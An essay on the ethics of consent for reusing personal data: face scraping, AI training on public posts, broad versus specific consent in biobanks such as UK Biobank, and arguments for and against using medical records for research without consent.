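Companies such as Clearview AI and PimEyes have collected portraits from the web and measured the faces in them, so that customers can search for a person by uploading a picture. Orrù describes an argument by the German legal scholars Stephan Schindler and Gerrit Hornung that people who posted their portraits did not make those measurements public. Extracting the measurements takes a special technical process, which suggests that people did not intend to share them. Someone who posts a picture from a party, for example, is only telling her friends where she was. Orrù finds the distinction between data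 and the information in them promising, but she asks which kinds of processing count as special. It is hard to say whether training a language model counts, since most of what the model learns from one blog post is ordinary English.

Publishing a post is best understood as giving permission to read it. If a developer may train on public posts without asking, the reason is that the authors have no right over this use or that something overrides their right. The developer should argue for one of those claims instead of saying that the authors agreed. It might also argue that training respects the norms of the place where the authors posted, which is the test of contextual integrity.

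### Why ask at all

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven main arguments for requiring consent in medicine, including those based on protection, autonomy, trust and self-ownership. For data reuse, the most important contrast is between requiring consent to protect people and requiring it to recognise their authority.

On the protective view, we should ask people because they know their own circumstances and will refuse what would hurt them. Andreotta and colleagues lean this way when they compare consent to deciding whether to get into a car with a drunk driver. They want people to have enough information to judge the risk. On the authority view, we should ask because the decision belongs to the person, whatever she would lose or gain. Manson takes a similar view when he calls a right-holder "a small-scale sovereign" over the things her rights protect.

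The philosopher Michelle Dempsey has tied the need for consent to well-being. On her view, you need someone's consent to punch him because it will hurt, and his consent allows you to disregard the pain. Healey rejects this and traces the need for consent to the person's right to control what happens to his body. If a barber gives a sleeping man an excellent free haircut, the man may look better and feel no worse, but he can still complain that nobody asked him.

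Suppose a hospital wants to reuse 10,000 patients' files in a study it expects to be harmless, but five of the patients have a reason to fear the study that the hospital can't see, such as a violent former husband on the research team. If the hospital asks everyone, those five can refuse, so the protective view gives it a good reason to ask. If the hospital somehow knew for certain that no patient was in that position, asking could no longer protect anyone, and the protective view would give it no reason to ask. The authority view still would, because on that view patients can object to the use of their files without permission even if they can't show that they lost anything. Manson quotes the legal scholar Henry Greely, who imagined a research subject exploding with "It's my blood, damn it" on learning that researchers had used her sample without permission.

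In practice a hospital is never certain that reuse will be harmless, so people who hold either view will often agree that it should ask. They will disagree more as the risk falls, because the protective reason for asking weakens while postage and staff time cost the same. The authority view also doesn't establish how strong its reason for asking is. Few people think that entering an open field without permission gives its owner as much to complain about as entering a bedroom does. The strength of the reason probably depends on how closely the thing is connected to the person's life.

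The two views also disagree about bad bargains. Suppose the writer agrees to a deal that will predictably lose her two of her three editors. The deal defeats the purpose of asking for her consent if that purpose was to protect her, but the deal is still valid if the purpose was to let her decide.

### The fiction objection

The most influential objection to relying on consent is that people may not really give it online. In the United States, Solove explains, a company typically posts a privacy notice and treats everyone who doesn't opt out as having agreed. The European Union requires a clear yes. Solove thinks the European rule is better, but that both mostly produce fictional consent. He cites a 2008 estimate that reading all the privacy notices one meets would take about 201 hours a year. Andreotta and colleagues cite the same study for a figure of 76 working days, about three times as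 long, but hardly anyone has time for either. Making people click doesn't help much. Solove reports that an "I agree" box next to a contract's terms raised the share of people who read them by 1%.

Reading more wouldn't solve the problem because, as Cofone argues, nobody can foresee what companies will infer. The benefit is also easier to see than the downside, since a shop can offer a customer a 10% discount on the spot in exchange for tracking her. Solove, an expert on privacy law, says his own decisions of this kind are wild guesses. Asking for consent more often makes things worse, because people who see a consent banner on every site click whatever makes it go away.

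Solove still wants a role for consent, because some people are happy to trade their data for discounts or free services and the government shouldn't make all such choices for them. He would treat most online consent as "murky" and let it authorise only limited uses. A company relying on it would have to obtain it without trickery, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own and avoid unreasonable risks to them. Many current laws let a company train AI on its users' data if it adds a sentence to its privacy notice, but under Solove's rule that sentence wouldn't authorise the training if users didn't reasonably expect it. His scheme relies mostly on limits on harm and a guess at what people would agree to, so he has moved a long way towards the harm-based justification while keeping the vocabulary of consent.

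Others reply that bad consent should be replaced with better consent. Solove would accept an opt-out where the risks are low. Elvy objects that a company relying on consent should obtain it validly at every level of risk, and that it is unclear where low risk ends. She thinks judges have shown how to test whether consent is valid. In a 2016 case about TransUnion, a US appeals court refused to presume that a person who clicks a box has notice of everything behind the links on the page. Andreotta and colleagues suggest contracts in pictures, along with committees that would review companies' data policies as research ethics committees review experiments. They note that a global company might ignore such a committee. A committee could also refuse an unfair request, but its approval would be a judgement about risk and fairness, not consent on anyone's behalf.

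Solove responds to calls for better consent by arguing that it can backfire, because a company with a recorded yes from every user may feel entitled to do more with the data than one that knows its permission is doubtful. This is a good reason to distrust cookie banners, but it has less force against consent that people give rarely and with care. The objection that consent is a fiction depends on how many requests people get and how little they can learn about each. A writer who gets one offer from one company, with a month to think and a lawyer to explain it, is closer to a patient discussing an operation than to someone clicking past a banner. Solove accepts that clear consent is possible in some circumstances.

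## Broad consent in biobanks

Biobanks usually ask blood donors for consent more carefully than websites do with cookie banners. Someone explains the project, and donors have time to think and lose nothing by refusing. But nobody can tell them which studies will use their blood.

A biobank stores biological samples, such as blood, urine or tissue, and data about the people who gave them, for future research. An ordinary medical trial recruits people for a study that is already planned. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) point out in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* that a biobank recruits them before anyone has thought of most of the studies, keeps their samples for years or decades, and may supply dozens or hundreds of new projects a year. Even the people running a biobank can't foresee all its uses. According to Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019) in *Authority and the Future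 of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, nobody anticipated how valuable it would be to sequence the whole genome of every stored sample, or that drug companies would invest in collections that began with public money.

The risks also differ from those of a trial. Once a donor has given blood, research on it can hardly injure her, but a leak of her records could expose her, or her blood could be used in research she thinks is wrong. Mikkelsen and colleagues observe that the chance of a leak depends mostly on how the biobank stores and shares its data, and much less on what any one study is about. A donor would therefore learn little about the main risk even from a full description of every study.

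### What each kind of consent asks of a donor

Researchers and ethicists have proposed several kinds of consent for this situation.

| Kind of consent | What the donor agrees to | What happens when a new study comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described study | Researchers ask her again |
| Blanket, or general | Any future research, without restrictions | Nobody asks her |
| Broad | A bounded range of future research, under stated rules | A committee checks that the study fits, and nobody asks her |
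| Tiered | The categories she ticks when she joins, such as cancer research | Staff check whether the study falls into a category she ticked |
| Dynamic | Whatever she selects on a website, where she can change her mind at any time | The website tells her about the study and, in the strict version, asks for her consent |
| Meta | A way of deciding, which she picks for each category of research or data | Researchers ask her or don't, depending on what she picked |

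Specific consent gives a donor the most control, but a large biobank could hardly operate with it. With 500,000 donors and 100 new studies a year, it would have to send 50 million requests a year, or about two a week to each donor. Many would stop reading and click yes, which ethicists call consent fatigue. Others would not answer, so the results would describe only the people who answered.

Tiered consent needs far fewer requests, but its categories don't always reflect what people meant to agree to. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a woman who agrees to cancer research on the assumption that it won't involve cloning human tissue. Years later cloning becomes important in some cancer research, and the biobank sends her samples to such a study because it recorded the category she chose but not her reason. Categories can also be hard to apply. Even a simple division between public and private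 research is difficult because so many public institutions work with companies.

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta-consent, which would let people choose how they give consent for different kinds of research. A donor might ask researchers to contact her about every study with military uses, for example, but give a single broad consent to publicly funded health research. People would set these preferences on reaching adulthood and get a reminder every few years.

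Writers disagree about what dynamic consent is. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022) treats it as a technology that could be used to obtain any of the other kinds of consent. Others reserve the term for a system for asking donors about each new study, which amounts to obtaining specific consent through a website.

### What UK Biobank's participants agreed to

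Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited half a million people aged 40 to 69 in England, Scotland and Wales. They gave blood and urine, answered questions about their lives and allowed continuing access to their medical records. *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) examines the paperwork, in which participants permitted long-term storage and use of their samples and information for "health-related research purposes", even after their incapacity or death, and gave up all rights to the samples. UK Biobank's stated aim was to improve the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness and to promote health throughout society.

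This is broad consent, but under UK data protection law UK Biobank relies on its legitimate interests and the public interest in health research, rather than on participants' consent, to handle the data lawfully.

Researchers who want the data apply to UK Biobank, whose own Access Committee decides. People involved in running the project have described access as "relatively permissive", because the committee mainly checks that the research is viable and meets the requirements. An internal advisory committee has replaced the independent council that used to oversee the project's ethics. A regional research ethics committee has approved UK Biobank as a whole, so projects that UK Biobank approves usually don't need their own ethics approval. *Genetic variants affect diurnal glucose levels throughout the day*, a study of blood sugar, was carried out under that general approval.

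Participants can withdraw at any time and for any reason. The blood sugar study left out everyone who had withdrawn by the time of its analysis. But withdrawal does not remove anyone's data from finished studies or from copies that approved researchers already hold. Participants who lose the mental capacity to decide can no longer withdraw, and UK Biobank keeps their data. This will affect more participants as they age, and the youngest are now in their mid-fifties and the oldest nearly ninety.

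In 2023 the press reported that UK Biobank had given insurance companies access to data. UK Biobank had promised in its information leaflet that insurers would not receive "any individual's information", and many people had taken this to mean that insurers would receive nothing. UK Biobank answered that participants had agreed to let approved researchers from all kinds of organisations use their data, and that measuring the risk of disease is health research. Barn replies that the leaflets mentioned companies only as developers of new treatments. People who commented on the plans before recruitment had raised concerns about insurance research.

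UK Biobank participants consented to "health-related research." If that phrase doesn't cover research by insurers, the insurers' studies fell outside the consent. If it does, many participants probably didn't know what they were agreeing to, and their consent may not be valid for that use.

Other disputes concern what happens to data once UK Biobank has shared it. The DNA-testing company 23andMe obtained UK Biobank data twice in 2022 and filed for bankruptcy in 2025, and Barn thinks the assets for sale plausibly included tools the company had built with the data. A researcher who received data in 2015 to study the genetics of height, body mass and cognitive ability later co-founded a company that screens embryos. In 2024 undercover reporters filmed members of a far-right group that promotes "race science" saying they had obtained the data. UK Biobank called the claim unfounded and said it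 had never approved any of the people named. Barn notes that an approved researcher could still have passed on a copy, and suggests a system like Finland's, where researchers analyse data inside a secure environment and can't export them.

That would help against leaks but do little about the embryo screening, because by then the company was using what researchers had learned from the participants. If a scientist publishes a list of gene variants associated with height, neither broad nor specific consent gives the donors control over who reads it.

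### Asking again about stored tissue

Hospitals often keep tissue from biopsies alongside a patient's records. UK Biobank asked the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the use of human tissue in England and Wales, whether permission to use medical records covered that tissue too. The Authority replied that new consent might be necessary. The consent form didn't mention tissue, and in UK Biobank's own survey about half of respondents had not realised that their records might include any. The Authority thought consent should ensure that people aren't surprised by what happens to their contributions.

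*The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 focus groups with 94 UK Biobank participants, conducted by researchers working for the biobank's ethics committee. Participants, including some who had never thought about stored tissue, did not want to be asked for consent again. They expected this to waste money and make people drop out because of the inconvenience. One said, "leave it up to them, it's their job". The researchers conclude that participants see their signature as the start of a relationship with UK Biobank, which they trust to make the decisions, and that maintaining this relationship matters more than the wording of an old form.

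The people in these groups were probably among UK Biobank's strongest supporters. Ninety of the 94 were white and 65 had been to college or university, although the researchers had tried to recruit a wider mix. The groups didn't include people who had left the project. One participant said his trust was partly due to the lack of any scandal. The groups finished in August 2023, before the press reported on the insurers and the race-science claim.

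The study also can't show that anyone consented. If 94 people say they would have agreed, that is hypothetical consent, and it comes from 94 people out of half a million. Their answers do help establish what participants thought they had agreed to at the start. If you tell a neighbour that he may borrow anything in your shed, your permission probably covers a bicycle you had forgotten about, but not a box of your old letters. Most of the focus group participants seem to have thought their original consent covered the tissue.

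### Types of action

Critics of broad consent say that people can't give informed consent to a study that nobody has described. A common reply is that all consent is to types of action, and *The ethics of biobanking* cites 2006 work by Mats Hansson and colleagues for this. Volunteers for an ordinary study agree to a type of procedure done by a type of person. If a researcher leaves and a colleague takes over, nobody thinks the volunteers have to sign again. On this view, broad consent covers a wider type of action.

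The reply defeats the objection that consent must describe every study, but it doesn't settle how broad a description can be before agreeing to it means very little. "Anything researchers like" is also a type of action, so the same argument would support blanket consent.

Sheehan and colleagues call the belief that only specific consent is valid the fallacy of specific consent. They repeat Mark Sheehan's 2011 argument that people often leave choices to others. If you ask a friend to order for you at a restaurant, you accept a dish you know nothing about, and nobody thinks your autonomy has suffered. But before you delegate a choice, you need to know how the other person will make it, what she values and what she is trying to achieve. Donors should therefore learn who will decide about access, by what rules and for what purpose. Sheehan and colleagues describe this as consent to a system of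 governance.

Letting a friend order for you at a restaurant is an easy case, though, because you know her, the menu limits what she can order, and you see what arrives. A biobank donor has never met the committee and has to look up the studies on a public list. The comparison works only if the biobank makes up for this, for example with clear limits on the research and regular reports about it.

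### A right to control

Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian legal scholar, objects to broad consent for a different reason. Even if it counts as informed, he argues, research participants have a continuing right to control their samples and health information, and broad consent gives them no meaningful way to exercise that right. A donor can withdraw entirely, but she can't allow a heart study and refuse an insurance study, and she usually hears about neither before it starts. In one survey, a relatively large number of people wanted some continuing control over tissue they had donated.

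Manson, who compared samples to a borrowed camera, accepts that donors have this right but denies that it obliges a biobank to offer them a choice about every study. A biobank doesn't wrong donors by not offering a choice they want, just as it doesn't wrong them by not offering a laptop they want. In ordinary research, if a study needs four blood samples and a volunteer is willing to give only two, the researchers don't have to redesign it for her. She can join on their terms or stay out. On his account, a donor who freely accepts a fixed offer is using her right to control, as the camera's owner does when she lends it to a friend she won't be able to reach.

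This seems correct, but Manson claims only that offering broad consent violates no right, not that biobanks should prefer it. His argument also depends on donors being free to refuse. A hospital that made treatment conditional on joining its biobank could also call that a fixed offer, but its patients would have little control.

Sheehan and colleagues go further and argue that researchers and the bodies that oversee them should decide which choices donors get. They compare research to a flight, where passengers decide whether to board but can't change the destination once the plane has left the gate. Research is similar, they say, because it depends on expertise and on people keeping to a plan that benefits others, whereas customers in a sandwich shop rightly choose their own fillings because the lunch is for them. But unlike donors who give broad consent, passengers know where the plane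 is going. Wiertz and Boldt also report an argument by Caulfield and Jane Kaye that only the public, not researchers or review boards, can decide what research is in the public interest. That is a good reason to give donors and other citizens a say in how a biobank runs, which takes much less work than asking every donor about every study.

### Making broad consent deeper

Mikkelsen and colleagues claim that a modified broad consent protects donors better than any of the alternatives. They ask whether each kind of consent informs donors about the relevant risks, lets them check the research against their values, and protects them for as long as the biobank holds their samples, with a real chance to leave. Ordinary broad consent informs donors well about risk, because a biobank that asks only once can take the time for a proper conversation about how it guards and shares data. It is worse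 at letting donors check research against their values and at protecting them over time, because they may forget that they ever joined.

Mikkelsen and colleagues would therefore add two requirements. For each proposed study, the biobank or an ethics board would have to decide whether it falls within the original consent, separately from any other ethical question and with minority views in mind. The biobank would also have to report to donors at fixed intervals, such as once a year, on recent results and newly approved research. The consent form would make these reports a condition, so the consent would no longer be valid if they stopped. They admit that a clearly defined scope will exclude some studies that donors would have accepted, and that some donors will still be included in research they would have refused.

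Wiertz and Boldt object that this reasoning treats consent mainly as protection from harm, although people may also want to decide which research to support. They doubt that any one kind of consent is best everywhere. Broad consent is easier to accept in a country with strict data protection, little inequality and well-founded trust in its health service. In *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024) propose keeping a digital record of each sample's uses, which a language model could explain to the donor on request. They also want to judge consent systems by how well they balance donors' autonomy against society's interest in medical progress. That would again require weighing harms and benefits, which valid consent was supposed to make less important.

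In *Dynamic consent*, Bruns and Winkler (2024) criticise asking donors to consent to each study. They argue that donors' wish to be informed doesn't justify this, because a biobank can tell them about every study and still give them only the option of withdrawing. They also argue that respecting people's autonomy doesn't mean acting on every choice they make. In their example, a donor called Melvin allows study A and refuses study B, but he may have pressed the wrong button, decided on a whim, or been unconsciously put off because a woman leads study B.

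The example of Melvin is less convincing than Bruns and Winkler's point about information. Doctors accept a patient's refusal of an operation without checking that she thought it through, and under broad consent Melvin could refuse to join for equally bad reasons. His case gives a biobank some reason not to build a "Reject" button for each study, but if the button existed and he pressed it, the biobank could hardly ignore his choice. Bruns and Winkler also mention a survey of German cancer patients, in which most preferred broad consent and specific consent was the least popular option. Rejecting broad consent to protect patients' autonomy would override the wishes of most of those surveyed.

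Permission without an end date is also a problem because people can't know what their future records will contain. A healthy man of 45 who gives a biobank access to his current and future medical records reveals little at first, but over the next thirty years those records may come to include depression, addiction or a sexually transmitted infection. He can withdraw, but only if he remembers what he signed, so he is largely responsible for protecting himself. It would help to set a time limit, say five years, after which the biobank would have to ask again before collecting newer records, though it could keep what it already had.

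UK Biobank reduces this risk by collecting coded entries about people's conditions rather than their doctors' notes or letters. Its permission has no time limit, however, and Barn reports that the biobank can now obtain records from family doctors without asking the doctor or the participant for approval again. Asking for approval every five years would hardly tire anyone out, but people who don't answer may differ from those who do, so the newer data would gradually describe a less typical group.

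### "AI development" in a company's terms

Broad consent is defensible if the research stays within a bounded field, someone independent checks that it does, donors keep hearing what happens, and they can withdraw. UK Biobank meets some of these conditions better than others. It limits research to health, though loosely, and participants in its focus groups remembered many messages about ethics and their right to withdraw. It is weakest on independent review, because most review now happens inside the organisation.

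Suppose a blogging site's terms allow the company to use people's posts for "AI development". The phrase specifies a technology but not a purpose. It covers a spam filter, a chatbot that competes with the site's own bloggers, and software that guesses which of them are depressed. Patients would learn about as much from a hospital form that allowed "research using statistics". Agreeing to the clause is therefore closer to blanket consent than to broad consent. The Havasupai people of Arizona objected to a much smaller change of purpose, when researchers used blood they had given for diabetes research to study other things. The company could easily write a narrower clause that covered only the site's own search and spam filters.

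No one independent of the company would normally check which uses the clause covers, either. The company wrote the clause, interprets it and profits from reading it broadly. It could appoint an outside committee to compare each new model with what users had agreed to, but the committee would have little to check against until the clause set some limits.

Keeping people informed would be easier for the company than for a biobank, because it already has their email addresses. Once a year it could email them a list of the models it had trained on their posts and the firms it had sold the posts to. An email announcing new terms tells people only what the company may do from now on.

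The company could promise bloggers who withdraw about as much as UK Biobank promises its participants. If a blogger closed her account, the company could keep her posts out of every later model. But removing them from a finished model may be very hard, and that model stays in use, whereas one participant hardly matters to the published result of a finished health study.

Even a clause that met all four conditions would have a problem that biobanks mostly avoid. People join a biobank to help research, whereas the blogger joined the site to write. If the company added the clause after she had been there ten years, she could refuse only by leaving, and she might lose her readers. The company could instead show her a separate, unticked box for AI training and keep her account the same whether or not she ticked it. Many people would probably leave the box empty, which may be why a company would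 rather put the clause in its terms.

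## Using medical records without asking

Unlike biobanks, which ask each donor at least once, hospitals hold files on millions of patients whom nobody has asked about research, and some of them have moved away or died. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, argue that researchers may use such files without consent when the risk to patients is minimal. Their justification is based on harm, but they also think that patients have a duty to help and that sharing their records is one way to do it.

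### The drowning child

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer thought that if he walked past a child drowning in a shallow pond, he plainly ought to wade in, even though it would muddy his clothes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues generalise the case into the duty of easy rescue, which requires people to help others greatly when doing so takes only a small sacrifice. France, Austria and some other European countries legally require passers-by to give this kind of help.

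A single medical record rarely saves anyone, so they add a collective version of the argument. Suppose a national blood shortage would end if everyone posted a vial containing a few millilitres of their blood. Each person ought to send one, even though the shortage would probably end without it. They think medical records are similar. A study of the side effects of statins, which lower cholesterol, needs data from very many people who take them, and its results help those people as well as patients in other countries.

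The whole argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People ought to help others greatly when it costs them little, and this also applies when the help comes from many people together.
2. Using a patient's record for research costs her little, because all it adds is a small risk that somebody exposes the record.
3. Research on records brings large benefits, including treatments that save lives.
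4. Asking for consent would reduce those benefits, because the people who agree differ from the people who refuse, and this distorts the results.
5. Researchers should therefore have access to records without consent when the risk is minimal and the research is valuable.

Because a pointless study rescues nobody, this argument doesn't permit one, though a justification based on harmlessness alone would. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also limit what patients must bear. If a study carries more than minimal risk, as research on mental health or very rare diseases may, researchers should ask for consent where they practicably can. Where they can't, the benefits must greatly outweigh the risks and the public must know about the research. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would also use taxes to compensate people harmed by a leak, without making them prove fault in court. Otherwise, an unlucky few would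 bear the harm from something that benefits everyone. Research that might cause grievous harm should go ahead only in an emergency. Their example of such research is a study of victims of extreme harassment, whose attackers could use a leak to find their homes.

### How small the risk is

Porsdam Mann and colleagues use a public list of breaches affecting at least 500 people, kept by the US health department (HHS), to estimate the risk. Between the end of 2009 and April 2016, hospitals and other care providers lost or exposed an average of 68,735 records a year. In a population of 318.9 million, each person had about a 0.02% chance a year of having a record lost or exposed, compared with about a 0.7% chance of being injured in a road accident. US rules count a risk as minimal if it is no greater than the risks of daily life or of a routine examination, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues conclude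 that most research on records passes both tests.

For a hospital network with a million records, an annual exposure rate of 0.02% would mean about 200 exposed records a year and 2,000 in a decade. Nobody knows what share of them would do damage. Many might do none, for example because a thief wiped a stolen laptop and sold it, but others might let a violent man find out where his ex-wife now gets treatment.

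Porsdam Mann and colleagues call the figure very rough. It leaves out the companies that store and process data for hospitals. Including them raises the average to about 1.07 million records a year, or 0.33% of the population. Porsdam Mann and colleagues exclude these companies because the companies don't do research and would have lost the records anyway, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure the risk that research adds. But the 0.02% doesn't measure that, since it covers all breaches at care providers and nobody knows how many involved research. The figures also predate 2024, when criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims, and exposed data on about 190 million people, more than half the country.

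Thefts on that scale partly support their argument. A patient who refuses to take part in research still has a record that thieves could steal, so refusing protects her only against whatever risk the researchers add. If they analyse the records inside a secure system and can't take copies away, they may add very little. Such systems can fail, though. UK Biobank (2026) reported that people had offered data from approved projects for sale online. In one case, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on a project used a colleague's login, exported the data and advertised it on the Chinese site Xianyu. UK Biobank believes nobody bought any of it.

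### What refusals do to a result

Consent bias is the error in a result caused by differences between people who agree and people who refuse. Suppose a region has 100,000 patients, of whom 10,000 have a certain disease, so the true rate is 10%. If researchers ask everyone for permission to read their records and half say yes, the rate they find depends on how many people with the disease are in that half.

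| Who agrees | Ill people in the study | Well people in the study | Rate the study finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and well people equally often | 5,000 | 45,000 | 10% |
| Ill people more often | 7,000 | 43,000 | 14% |
| Ill people less often | 3,000 | 47,000 | 6% |

Ill people might agree more often because they want a cure, or less often because they are tired or ashamed. With half the patients missing, the study could in principle find any rate from 0% to 20%. A larger study wouldn't correct this. If ten million people answered in the same proportions, the researchers would still find 14%, and their smaller margin of error would make the wrong answer look more reliable.

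When ill people are more likely than well people to let researchers use their records, a study can overestimate how common a disease is and still compare groups fairly accurately. Suppose 20% of smokers and 7.5% of non-smokers have the disease, which makes smokers 2.7 times as likely to have it. If 70% of ill people and 48% of well people agree, whether or not they smoke, the study finds rates of about 27% and 11%, which are both too high, but the ratio is still about 2.5. A planner who relied on these rates would buy too many hospital beds, but a researcher asking whether smoking is dangerous would get roughly the right answer. The comparison would also be wrong if ill smokers were especially reluctant to agree, perhaps because they expect to be blamed.

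It is hard to establish how often this happens in practice. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a review of 17 studies in which people who agreed to research on their records differed from people who didn't in age, sex, race, education, income and health. The differences followed no consistent pattern that researchers could correct for. In a later review, about half of patients consented. After Hamburg's cancer registry had to obtain consent, registrations fell by 70% and research on the registry stopped. With a drop that large, a city with 1,000 new cancers a year would appear to have only 300.

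These figures show that consent requirements shrink samples and change who is in them, but not how wrong the medical findings were. Mark Rothstein and Abigail Shoben argued in 2013 that the error is usually small and that statistical methods can reduce it further. Rolf Groenwold and colleagues replied that using other numbers in the same hypothetical study produced very large errors. They added that researchers can't know the true size of the error, because they never see the records of the people who refused. That seems right, so a researcher can rarely prove whether asking would ruin a study.

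### Ploug's objections

Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, disputes every step of the argument. He starts by defining a duty of rescue as a duty to prevent harm, which is narrower than a duty to provide any large benefit. You must pull a drowning child out of a pond, but you needn't buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing, even if it would cost you little and delight her. This definition weakens the argument only to a limited extent, since a good deal of medical research does aim to prevent death and illness.

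His doubts about the benefits are more serious. A study may find nothing or only confirm what doctors already know, and even a useful finding may never reach patients, or may lead to a drug that few can afford. Ploug points out that people can prevent harm more directly by giving blood or donating to famine relief. But sharing a record takes no time or money, so people can do it as well as these other things.

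He also thinks that Porsdam Mann and colleagues underestimate what patients lose. In the surveys he cites, 68% to 82% of people worried about the privacy or security of their health records or about how the health system exchanges them, and 66% had privacy concerns about sharing health information for research. Because of such worries, 12% to 15% withheld information from health staff. A patient who hides her drinking from her doctor may get the wrong treatment, and her record will mislead researchers.

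These percentages describe worry about health records in general, though, and much of that worry would probably remain if researchers asked permission every time. The argument depends on how many more patients would hide things if research without consent became normal and they knew about it, which none of these figures measures. The figures do show that a fairly large group already keeps things from doctors to protect their privacy, so a careless policy could do real damage.

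The other harms Ploug describes arise even if nobody leaks a record. One registry study found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost society about €1,400 a year more in health care than the average person. Ploug worries that such findings give people another reason to look down on the obese, or encourage them to treat every meal as a medical decision. These are reasonable worries about what researchers study, but individual consent is a poor way to deal with them, because an obese man who refuses to share his record will suffer from the stereotype just as much if enough other people agree to share theirs.

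Ploug argues that if using everyone's records avoids consent bias and so gives better results, that is a reason to make participation compulsory once people have a duty to take part, but it can't create the duty. Porsdam Mann and colleagues could answer that some rescues work only if nearly everybody joins in, just as a bucket line at a fire fails when half the people leave. In that case the bias affects how much good each contribution does, and so whether the duty applies. This answer works for a cancer registry, but less well for a study that would have reached much the same result with half the patients.

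He adds that review committees can't protect people's values, because they don't know what those values are. He also cites an American survey about a national biobank, in which 75% said that being asked to consent to each use would increase their trust. The UK Biobank participants who discussed stored tissue wanted the opposite, so how much people want to be asked probably depends on how much they already trust the organisation.

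### From a duty to give to a right to take

Even if Ploug is wrong and patients do have a duty to share their records, it doesn't follow that researchers may take them without asking. Someone who owes you $50 has a definite duty to pay, but you can't take the money out of her purse. You have to ask for it and, if she refuses, go to court. Similarly, a patient might be wrong to refuse a harmless study and still have the right to decide.

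A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a cabin without permission because it is an emergency, but researchers usually have time to ask. Their case is closest to the hiker's when the danger is serious and asking would defeat the purpose. For example, a health service may need complete records to find out whether a new drug is killing people.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues instead compare research on medical records without consent to the small burdens that societies already impose for the common good, such as taxes, jury service and, in some countries, compulsory vaccination, which causes a mild to moderate reaction in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 cases. But legislators created those burdens openly, with limits that a court can enforce. If research on records is like taxation, anyone who does it, including a company, needs a public decision that permits the use and must stay within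 its limits, even if people ought to share their records.

Ploug doubts that records are like taxes. He draws on the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who distinguishes the strict duty to rescue an accident victim when nobody else can help from a looser duty to aid people in need, which leaves you free to choose whom to help and how much. On her view, the state may collect money to carry out the looser duty, but it has less right to demand other kinds of contribution. Ploug thinks records are among these other kinds because they reveal who you are and directly affect a particular piece of research. He compares someone who donates to a terrorist group with someone who carries its explosives, and says the second is more responsible for what happens. He concludes that a patient should be able to choose what her record helps to achieve. His argument is persuasive when she finds a study immoral,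 but much less so when her record is used to count heart attacks.

In *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research*, Angela Ballantyne and Owen Schaefer (2018) accept a duty to share data, and they think it justifies allowing more research on identifiable records without explicit consent. For some studies, they say, a review board should ask how much the research serves the public good and whether the researchers have involved the public and been open about their work, instead of whether getting consent would be practical. This helps justify using records without consent, because a public body would decide what patients owe, instead of the researchers who want the data. But it doesn't explain why patients who object shouldn't be able to opt out, and it depends on the public knowing how their records are used. England's care.data scheme, which would have collected records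 from general practitioners (GPs), failed partly because many people didn't know about it. Its organisers relied on a leaflet that was supposed to reach 99% of households, but fewer than a third of people in a BBC poll said they had received it.

### Rules that combine the two

Under the US federal rules, a review board can waive consent only if the research involves no more than minimal risk and the waiver won't harm the patients' rights and welfare. The study must also be impractical to do without the waiver and, if it uses identifiable data, impractical to do without them. Where appropriate, researchers should inform patients afterwards. The limits on risk come from the harm-based justification. The practicability condition makes sense only if researchers are normally expected to ask, since otherwise they wouldn't need a reason not to. If someone has already refused broad consent for storing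 or reusing her identifiable data, the board can't waive her consent to that. Later studies can rely on an earlier waiver, as *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) did when it tested AI systems on hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess.

England relies more on an opt-out. Since 2018 patients have been able to tell the National Health Service (NHS) not to use confidential information that identifies them for research and planning, though their doctors can still use it for their care. The opt-out doesn't apply to information that no longer identifies patients, to studies they have agreed to join, or to some uses that the law or an overriding public interest requires, such as controlling an epidemic. Researchers who want identifiable records without consent also need official approval, and to get it they have to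 show that asking patients wouldn't be practicable.

An opt-out distorts results much less than a request for consent. If 5% of the 100,000 imaginary patients opted out, and they were twice as likely as average to have the disease, researchers would find a rate of 9.5% instead of 10%. But it is doubtful that silence under such a system amounts to consent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports that a plan to collect GP data in 2021 raised the share of people opting out from below 1% to above 5%. In a population of 57 million, that is an increase of more than two million people. Some probably changed their minds because of the plan, but many had presumably never heard of the choice. The English rule is best understood as a harm-based justification that gives each patient a veto, not as a way of obtaining consent.

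Trust affects how many people use that veto. In an August 2026 letter, the health innovation minister, James Frith, told a parliamentary committee that about 60,000 more people had opted out in four months. He linked this to mistrust of Palantir, the US company behind a new NHS data platform. The increase is only about 0.1% of the population, but a government that shares people's data in ways they dislike can cause consent bias even when it doesn't ask for their consent.

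The European Health Data Space will use a similar system when most of its rules on secondary use begin to apply in March 2029. People will be able to opt out without giving a reason and change their minds later, but researchers who already have a permit can keep using their data. Member states may also let public bodies use the records of people who opted out, if the purpose is an important public interest and they can't get the data in time any other way. The regulation therefore treats refusal as a strong reason against using a record, but one that a sufficient public need can outweigh. It also forbids some harmful uses whatever the patient has chosen, including using records to refuse them insurance.

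### Training AI on patients' records

Sebastian Müller's *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development by sharing electronic health records?* (2022) examines three arguments for such a duty, based on easy rescue, on low risks and high benefits, and on property rights. Müller rejects all three because they rely on premises that don't hold for medical AI, rely on poor analogies, or ignore serious risks in sharing records and using the resulting systems. He prefers to speak of civic responsibilities that differ between groups and situations.

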